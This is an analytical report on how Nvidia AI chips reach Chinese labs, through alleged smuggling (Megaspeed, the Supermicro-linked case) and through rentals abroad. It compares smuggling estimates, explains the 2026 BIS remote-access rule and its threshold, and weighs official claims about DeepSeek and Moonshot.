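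The smuggling allegation against Megaspeed rests mainly on an audit that could not account for all its chips. Nvidia carried out the audit in late 2025 at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. This could be true, because new servers do wait in warehouses until a data centre has power for them. But a warehouse count by the seller isn't very reassuring, given the alleged replicas in the Supermicro-linked case.

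Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. In late November 2026 Washington blacklisted the company and several related firms over concerns that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users, TechSpot reports. Those concerns are about risk and do not amount to a finding that chips went to China. Bloomberg has linked the Shanghai data centre with the Gigabyte system to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed; the company says she left in August 2025. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

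So the imports, the rentals and the first failed count are reasonably well established, while nobody has publicly shown where the 50,000 chips were.

### How Nvidia's account changed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. According to Grunewald, he maintained this for a long time while lobbying to sell more chips there. As late as November 2026, he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

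On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

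The two halves of this position are compatible. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to cloud companies and resellers, and a company several steps up the chain may not have broken any rule if it didn't know what the last buyer would do. The senators are trying to find out whether Nvidia knew. In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative, which is another reason for someone other than Nvidia to recount Megaspeed's chips.

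Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying that any smuggling happened, so Huang's admission is strong evidence that it does, but almost no evidence about its scale.

### Estimating the total

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China during 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It ran many simulations of two smuggling routes, varying the assumptions. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large volumes from server makers and send on a portion. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

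As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock the sellers mentioned implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS describes these data as patchy and likely unreliable, which seems right, since a seller can advertise chips that belong to someone else or don't exist.

Epoch AI's study, published in April 2026, gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chips are converted to H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, so a B200 counts as about two and a half. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, and the top of the range would be more than half.

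This figure comes from two calculations. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Supermicro's and Megaspeed's servers make up about 90% of that. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are typically about 80% accurate, which reduces this to roughly 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true total is about 600,000.

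The result depends heavily on that last step. With a detection rate of 10%, the same calculation gives 1.5 million, and with 80% it gives 190,000. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. These may be decent analogies, but there is little direct evidence about how often chip smugglers get caught.

The other calculation uses sales inside China. Selling controlled chips is not illegal there, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors claiming to sell the chips, and The New York Times counted nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplies a range for the number of vendors by a range for the chips each one sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first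 calculation.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets, and includes an estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk's total starts from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market calculation from CNAS. Part of the gap between the last two totals comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts for more.

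For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since the US government began allowing those sales in December 2025. All these smuggling estimates count only hardware physically moved into China, so they exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### What trade statistics can add

Researchers can look for smuggling in customs records without relying on indictments or vendors. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

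Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because smugglers have reason to misdeclare their cargo in Malaysia but not in China. An honest declaration in Malaysia could expose a shipment that breaks American rules or, since 2025, one that lacks a Malaysian permit. The cargo isn't contraband in China, so the importer can declare it accurately.

Causes other than smuggling can inflate the gap. Customs services generally record imports by the country where the goods were made, so if a server is built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never enter the export statistics. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and an intermediary may add a large markup. The category "servers" also includes many machines without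 controlled chips. None of these obviously explains a sixfold difference, but together they could account for a good part of it. The gap can also understate smuggling, because it misses servers that are smuggled by other routes or declared as something else both on export and on arrival in China.

Converting dollars into chips adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI equates Supermicro's $2.5 billion of servers with about 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 per chip. At that price, the Malaysian gap would correspond to about 100,000 chips. If the Chinese declarations reflect black-market prices, which Epoch AI estimates are 1.5 to 2 times as high, the gap would correspond to about 50,000 to 70,000 chips.

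Import figures for a single country are much weaker evidence of smuggling than a mismatch between two countries' figures. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Smugglers might have been routing chips through Malaysia, but Malaysia might equally have been building data centres, and buyers were also stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

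Records of individual shipments are stronger evidence, but they cover much smaller amounts. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro-linked scheme moved nearly 40 times that value in a few weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it could count only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

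### From a delivery to a model

Together, the plea deal, the Shanghai server, the open market in China and Huang's testimony make it very likely that controlled chips have reached China illegally in large numbers. Linking those chips to any particular model is much harder. The Justice Department's release on the Supermicro-linked case refers to "customers in China" without naming one. The buyers C4ADS could name were universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. That is far too few to pretrain a model like DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for which Will DePue's central estimate was 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells.

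The number of smuggled chips also doesn't show whether they were used to train a leading model. At Epoch AI's implied prices, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would have held around 16,000 chips, several times the number that DePue estimates for training V4-Pro. A single lab could have put them in one cluster and trained a leading model. But one vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If fifty companies each had a few hundred chips, they could run a lot of inference, but none could train a frontier model.

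CNAS found that, of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware was publicly known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This shows how much Chinese labs relied on foreign hardware, but much of that hardware could have been H800s and other chips that Nvidia sold legally. Documents that connect particular banned servers to a named developer are rare. Chinese financing filings appear to connect such servers to Moonshot, which disputes them.

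## Renting controlled chips in other countries

A Chinese lab can use Nvidia chips without smuggling them into China. It can rent a cluster in Malaysia or Thailand, run it from Beijing over the internet and download the finished model. Ordinary rentals were legal under the usual reading of US law until 19 November 2026, when the remote-access rule took effect.

### How a lab trains a model from another country

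Typically, a company outside China buys the servers, installs them in a data centre and rents them to a Chinese lab while keeping ownership of the chips. The contract covers a set number of chips for a period of months. The lab's engineers log in from China, copy their training data and software to the site, start the training run and restart it when a machine fails. The training program regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, and the lab downloads the final version.

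The owner of the chips may not own the data centre that houses them. Megaspeed, for instance, put its servers in other firms' data centres and rented the servers to Alibaba. A reseller can also operate between the owner and the lab, and then perhaps only the reseller knows who is using the chips.

A developer that rents chips abroad sends its training data to the site and gets the trained weights back. For a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the 33 trillion training tokens would take up about 130 terabytes at four bytes each, which a ten-gigabit connection can carry in a little over a day. The 1.6 trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up 3.2 terabytes and need about 45 minutes. The much heavier traffic between chips during training stays on the site, so training runs at about the same speed even if the engineers are 4,000 kilometres away.

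### ByteDance's plan for Malaysia

These rentals can be large. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips in total. According to Reuters' summary of the article, the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, and ByteDance wanted it for research and development outside China and to serve customers around the world.

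Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which assembles servers with Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Aolani would also formally own and operate the cluster. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was holding parallel talks about capacity in Indonesia. The Journal's sources described a plan, so 36,000 is the number of chips intended for the cluster.

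If ByteDance could run the chips at 35% of their top speed, a cluster of this size could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in about four days. ByteDance would presumably use many of the chips for inference and smaller experiments, but it could also train models with far more compute than DeepSeek used.

Chinese chips would be a poor replacement. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The institute put US output at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei's would be about 70,000 to 140,000. If a B200 counts as roughly one B300, ByteDance's order in Malaysia alone would equal a quarter to a half of Huawei's production for the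 year.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

American export law regulates the movement of goods. When a server goes from Taiwan to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, the shipment ends in Malaysia. If a Chinese lab rents the chips, they stay there, and only a file that the lab produced goes to China. This fits the position on cloud computing that BIS had held since 2009, and BIS took a similar view of software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company that let foreigners use a program on its American server was not exporting the program, as long as they couldn't download it or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

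Whether a licence was needed depended largely on who owned the chips. If ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary had bought the B200s, the seller would have needed one under the headquarters rule. With Aolani as the buyer, ByteDance could run the same jobs on the same chips without a licence, at least if Aolani really owned the cluster. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia held that ByteDance could legally use the cluster as long as the cluster's builders complied with US export controls.

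Many people in Washington regarded renting controlled chips abroad as a loophole. In its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (February 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to close it by passing a bill that the House had already approved by a large majority. But the government had also just opened a legal path for selling H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals about US goals.

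### The remote-access rule

BIS released the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, before the Senate acted. According to its press release, however, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

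The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to a significant volume of computing power. The data centre can be in any foreign country. The requirement also covers customers from Macau and the other countries in Group D:5, the arms-embargo list. The section doesn't declare renting to be an export, but makes the licence requirement for a chip depend on what the data centre will do with it. The bureau will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that ByteDance would face if it tried to buy the same chips for a subsidiary in Kuala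 Lumpur.

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge from evidence that a company deliberately avoided the facts. So a server maker can't protect itself by never asking whom a data centre serves. BIS has said it expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

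The section also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips after buying them. Suppose a Thai operator bought 2,000 B200s in December 2026 to serve local banks and began renting them to a Shenzhen company a year later. The new use would count as a transfer within Thailand, and the operator would need a licence before renting them out. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even for an operator that took no part in the original export. Companies also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

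"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the combined TPP of all the chips involved. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the requirement by splitting one large cluster between two connected buildings.

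The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the government published it. New chip shipments needed licences at once, apart from a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Some press reports confused this grace period with the start of the rule. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mistakenly wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

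BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it doesn't consider them a comparable threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance because TikTok depends on such a system. But the same B200 can be used to rank videos and later to train a language model. To rely on the exemption safely, an operator has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

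A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption covers only this country-based requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence for chips it knows will serve large Chinese customers.

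Under the new rule, any servers that Aivres had not yet shipped to ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would need a licence because of both the destination and the customer. Aolani would have until February to get permission for servers already in use, unless those servers ran only recommender systems.

### What fits under the threshold

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that fit under it. For the H100, 12,000,000 divided by about 15,800 is about 760 chips. For the B200, with a TPP of roughly 36,000, it is about 330. ByteDance wanted 500 systems of 72 chips each, and 330 B200s would fit in fewer than five of them. At the price the ByteDance plan implies, about $69,000 per chip including the rest of the system, the 330 chips would cost around $23 million.

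To see what a lab could do with a cluster of this size, assume that it runs for 90 days and that the engineers achieve 35% utilization, meaning that the chips do useful work at 35% of their top speed. Each B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days are about 7.8 million seconds:

330 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cluster would need about five months to match it. V4-Pro, at just under 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 14 months. Both times would halve if the lab used 8-bit arithmetic throughout and kept the same utilization.

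The next table compares some known or estimated clusters with the threshold, treating all Blackwell chips as B200s.

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2, Korea | 512 B200s | 18 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue's central estimate | 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells | 36 to 54 | 3 to 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DePue's best estimate | 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells | 72 to 90 | 6 to 7.5 |
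| ByteDance's plan for Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1,300 | 108 |

All of these clusters are above the threshold, though DePue's lowest plausible figure for V4-Flash, 250 chips, would be below it. The threshold therefore seems well placed to cover the rental of a cluster for a leading model. But it limits the speed of computing, not the total. A lab can rent 330 B200s for as long as it likes, and in five months it could do as much computing as DeepSeek did for V3, released in December 2024. That delay is a real handicap when the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one, but the threshold is far from a ban on training abroad.

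A lab could also rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. This would work well for experiments, inference and generating artificial training data, which divide easily into independent pieces, but badly for pretraining a single model, because the sites would have to exchange results constantly. However, methods of training one model across distant data centres have matured rapidly since 2023, according to a RAND study summarised by chipbriefing (2026) in *Weekly*. Joining the sites in this way might make them "linked", but if the customer connected them, each operator could plausibly claim not to have known.

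In the preamble, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether operators must add up the capacity of all their Chinese customers. If they must, a site could serve only one Chinese customer with 300 B200s without a licence, rather than ten such customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how capacity is added up. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

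### The dispute over earlier rentals

BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" and points out that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a licence. One could read this as claiming that some earlier rentals were also illegal, because the chips were "for" the Chinese tenant from the start. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the rule's assertions on this point contestable and advises operators to assess their enforcement risk.

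There are good reasons to contest a broad version of that claim. BIS had told the industry for 17 years that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and companies invested on that basis. The House passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that they did not already cover it. In the rule, BIS says that it is "establishing new restrictions", and it gives existing services 90 days to get a licence instead of ordering them to stop. A data centre that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off supplies than a charge of past wrongdoing.

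The government's case is stronger when a cluster is built around one customer. Aolani told the Journal that it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so the ByteDance plan would have made it roughly 25 times larger. It is reasonable to ask whether a company in that position is buying chips for its own cloud business or for ByteDance. The size of the order doesn't show which, because large suppliers often expand for a single big contract, and formal ownership has legal consequences. A court would probably want to see who paid for the servers, who bore the loss if the deal failed and whether Aolani could rent the chips to anyone else.

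All the models that DePue matched to Blackwell came out before 19 November 2026. If their developers rented the chips from independent foreign companies, the new licence requirement can't retroactively make that training a violation, and the case would have to rest on the older rules.

### Finding the real customer

The new requirement only works if operators and exporters can find out who is using the chips, and their record isn't encouraging. Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at CNAS, wrote in July 2026 that Shenzhen University had used A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud service, and that this came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Nie, who is quoted in chipbriefing, wants cloud companies to verify their users' identities and report them to the authorities, under rules similar to banks' "know your customer" rules. Buyers of licensed H200s in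 China already have to screen their remote users, under a condition that BIS set in January 2026 and published in the Federal Register.

A customer can hide behind a new company in Singapore with a local director, and the operator may see only a contract, regular payments and encrypted traffic. The high threshold makes checking easier because the operator doesn't have to investigate small, short rentals. A tenant that wants 330 B200s for months is a major customer that will negotiate the price, ask for engineering support and need a lot of storage, which gives the operator a chance to ask questions. Checking is harder when four tenants rent 100 chips each and turn out to have the same owner.

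The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't obviously cover a chip that an American cloud company buys and runs in Virginia, even if a customer in Shenzhen rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the controls to cloud access. In July, chipbriefing wrote that the Senate would probably pass it.

### Enforcement and its costs

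Illegal rentals are harder to investigate than smuggling because no server is missing from its recorded location. The evidence consists of contracts, payment records and computer logs held by a foreign company. BIS would pursue such cases with an annual enforcement budget equal to roughly 2% of the reported hardware cost of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. It will also have to process licence applications from non-American buyers in five countries, several of which are building data centres quickly.

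The US government's main leverage is probably its control over future chip supply. A data-centre operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington, whether or not anyone could prove a case against it in court. BIS also says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats could be more effective than inspections, although they work less well on an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

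Two Singaporean ministries responded that they were consulting affected companies about the impact and "do not condone" the use of links to Singapore to get around other countries' export laws, according to Mercer (2026), in *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*. Cloud companies in the region have some reason to complain. A Malaysian firm now needs a licence to buy advanced chips even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia can get the same chips without one as long as the exporter files its reports.

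American sellers may also lose business. *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington policy institute American Action Forum, lists a loss of international market share among the risks of wider export controls. The loss is likely to be small in the short run because chips are scarce. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that demand had exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts and that new factories take years to build. If ByteDance can't use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, Nvidia can presumably sell them to someone else. The risk to market share will be greater if supply catches up, or if Southeast Asian operators come to see American chips as unreliable and Chinese ones become good enough to replace them.

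### The first weeks

Tencent and Alibaba issued warnings in the days after the announcement. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported a more specific forecast in November 2026, saying that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

That is a large effect, but the forecast is hard to test. It depends on what counts as a major release, since twelve months passed between Kimi K2 and K3 but only four between K3 and K3.1 Pro. It also assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule does not cover smaller rentals and allows licences for larger ones. Moonshot might also benefit if investors and officials expect delays.

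Experts told the news agency AFP that the tighter restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term and giving Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) appeared eight days after the rule took effect, when existing rentals still had most of their 90 days to run. Any models released that winter would mostly have been in training before then, so a slowdown caused by the rule is unlikely to show up before the spring of 2027.

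## What officials and the press allege about DeepSeek and Moonshot

Much of what the public has heard about the chips behind particular Chinese models comes from American officials, members of Congress and journalists' unnamed sources. They may know things that customs records don't show, such as which company ordered a server and where it is now, but outsiders usually can't check their claims. A claim deserves more weight if the speaker was in a position to know, is named, shows documents and has little to gain, and if later evidence supports it. The claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot are particularly detailed.

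### Congress and the 60,000 chips

On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published an investigative report on DeepSeek. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said the lab had "reportedly" used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have been obtained by circumventing US export controls.

The committee took the number from an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry (Claims Journal, 2025). Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, notes that the 60,000 chips were a mix of H100s, A100s, H800s and H20s. Chinese companies could buy A100s freely until 2022, H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, so the total is a poor guide to how many chips DeepSeek had no lawful way to buy. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025), in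 *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, quote the committee's phrase "currently restricted from export", which also covers chips that were legal when DeepSeek got them. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, the vast majority of the chips behind V3 and R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, were H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold freely.

The House Select Committee on China soon stopped qualifying its claim. In *The Select* (2025), its newsletter of 25 April, it said that chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. In January 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing the April 2025 report in a footnote. The committee said in a later report that the 2025 investigation had "revealed" training on restricted chips. Both the letter and the later report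 cite the committee's own work, so these statements repeat one estimate and don't independently confirm it.

Moolenaar's letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), contains some new evidence from documents the committee obtained from Nvidia. They show that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. According to one of them, the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which is about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The documents cover 2024, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026), a Reuters article. Those the committee quotes about DeepSeek's hardware point to H800s, which the lab may well have bought lawfully before the 2023 limits. They also may not be independent of DeepSeek, because the sentence about GPU-hours appears word for word in DeepSeek's technical report on V3.

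Moolenaar was also arguing for strict enforcement of the conditions on H200 sales, even if that ended the sales. But he conceded in the same letter that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist when Nvidia helped it.

### Shell companies, dismantled servers and Inner Mongolia

In June 2025 a senior State Department official who would not be named told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said DeepSeek had "sought to use shell companies" in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there.

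The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had successfully evaded the controls. "Access" to H100s does not necessarily imply smuggling, because it could mean owning them or renting them, which was generally legal at the time. The official gave no details about the shell companies. DeepSeek didn't respond to questions about its chips. Nvidia said only that it did not support companies that had violated the controls. Asked about sanctions on DeepSeek, the official said the department had "nothing to announce at this time".

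That December, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) gave the most detailed account of smuggling. Six people "with knowledge of the matter" said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. They said smugglers had first sent the chips to data centres in countries that could buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought the equipment into China in pieces.

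The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays more detail about the alleged smuggling method. Nvidia or its partners allegedly installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asia before dealers took them apart, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. The smugglers reportedly relied on eight-chip servers, which are smaller than Nvidia's 72-chip systems. If this is right, an inspection at installation would have found a real data centre with all its chips, and only a later inspection could have exposed the scheme.

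Six sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but readers can't tell whether all six saw the chips or some heard about them from the others, or whether the sources worked for DeepSeek, a dealer or a competitor. The Information published no shipping papers or serial numbers. The reported number of chips is at least plausible, since it fits Will DePue's later estimate for V4-Pro.

DeepSeek did not respond, according to The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips* reports that Nvidia told CNBC it had seen no substantiation of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners, and had received no tips about any. A spokesperson added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive."

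Nvidia denied having evidence of the scheme. It did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwells, which it was in a poor position to know. Its description "far-fetched" also looks less credible now. According to prosecutors, brokers in the Supermicro-linked case were preparing replica servers for an inspection that same month. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, after US investigators asked for its sales records. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate that he believed smuggling was happening. None of this shows that DeepSeek received any chips, but it does refute the objection that such a scheme is too elaborate to be real.

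In February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official made a more direct claim, in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. That location would rule out foreign rental and mean that somebody had moved the chips into China, almost certainly without a licence. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment.

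The official's claim only partly confirms The Information's story, though Reuters presented it as the US government's confirmation. Officials can see intelligence that journalists can't, and they have good reasons not to describe it, so the refusal to explain isn't suspicious in itself. But the official may have relied on the same people who spoke to The Information, in which case the two reports would be one piece of evidence.

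The US government was then deciding whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s, and critics of chip exports immediately cited the claim. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that leading Chinese AI companies were "brazenly violating" the controls. Saif Khan, another former White House official, referred to their "reliance on smuggled Blackwells". Both went further than the unnamed official, who had not said how DeepSeek got the chips.

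The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from the model. A model without traces would have seemed to confirm this prediction. DeepSeek released V4 in April, and it is probably the model the official meant, since Reuters had expected the new model within days. In November, DePue, of Unemployment Labs, found patterns matching Blackwell in V4's weights. The prediction therefore seems to have failed, perhaps because DeepSeek didn't know about this particular trace. But the patterns support the official's claim about the type of chip, with a different kind of evidence. Nothing public has confirmed the location in Inner Mongolia.

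### What Kratsios said about Moonshot

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers". He wrote that it had also "accessed" such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

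Kratsios's sentence about chips contains two allegations with different legal consequences. "Acquired" suggests that Moonshot bought servers or took possession of them, which would have required a licence under the headquarters rule wherever the servers were. Kratsios gave no seller, place, date or quantity. "Accessed" suggests rental or some other remote use. On the usual reading of the rules, that was lawful in July 2026 as long as the chips really belonged to an independent foreign company. Kratsios used the word "likely" about the training, so that part is an inference, and he did not name K3 in that sentence.

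News reports left out much of this. Chiacu reported for Reuters that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand, combining the two allegations. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* omitted "likely". In OODAloop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, Kratsios says that Moonshot trained K3 at a data centre in Thailand, where Chinese access to Nvidia chips might be permitted. But The Next Web reported that he had accused Moonshot of acquiring Blackwells illegally. Depending on which article they read, readers could think that the White House had alleged a crime or described a legal rental.

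Kratsios cited no basis for the chip claim. His phrase "We have information" referred to the distillation, and CyberScoop notes that he didn't explain how the government had learned of that either. Still, his statement is somewhat stronger than the anonymous ones about DeepSeek, because a White House adviser could well have seen intelligence about Moonshot's chips and a named official faces consequences if a claim turns out to be false.

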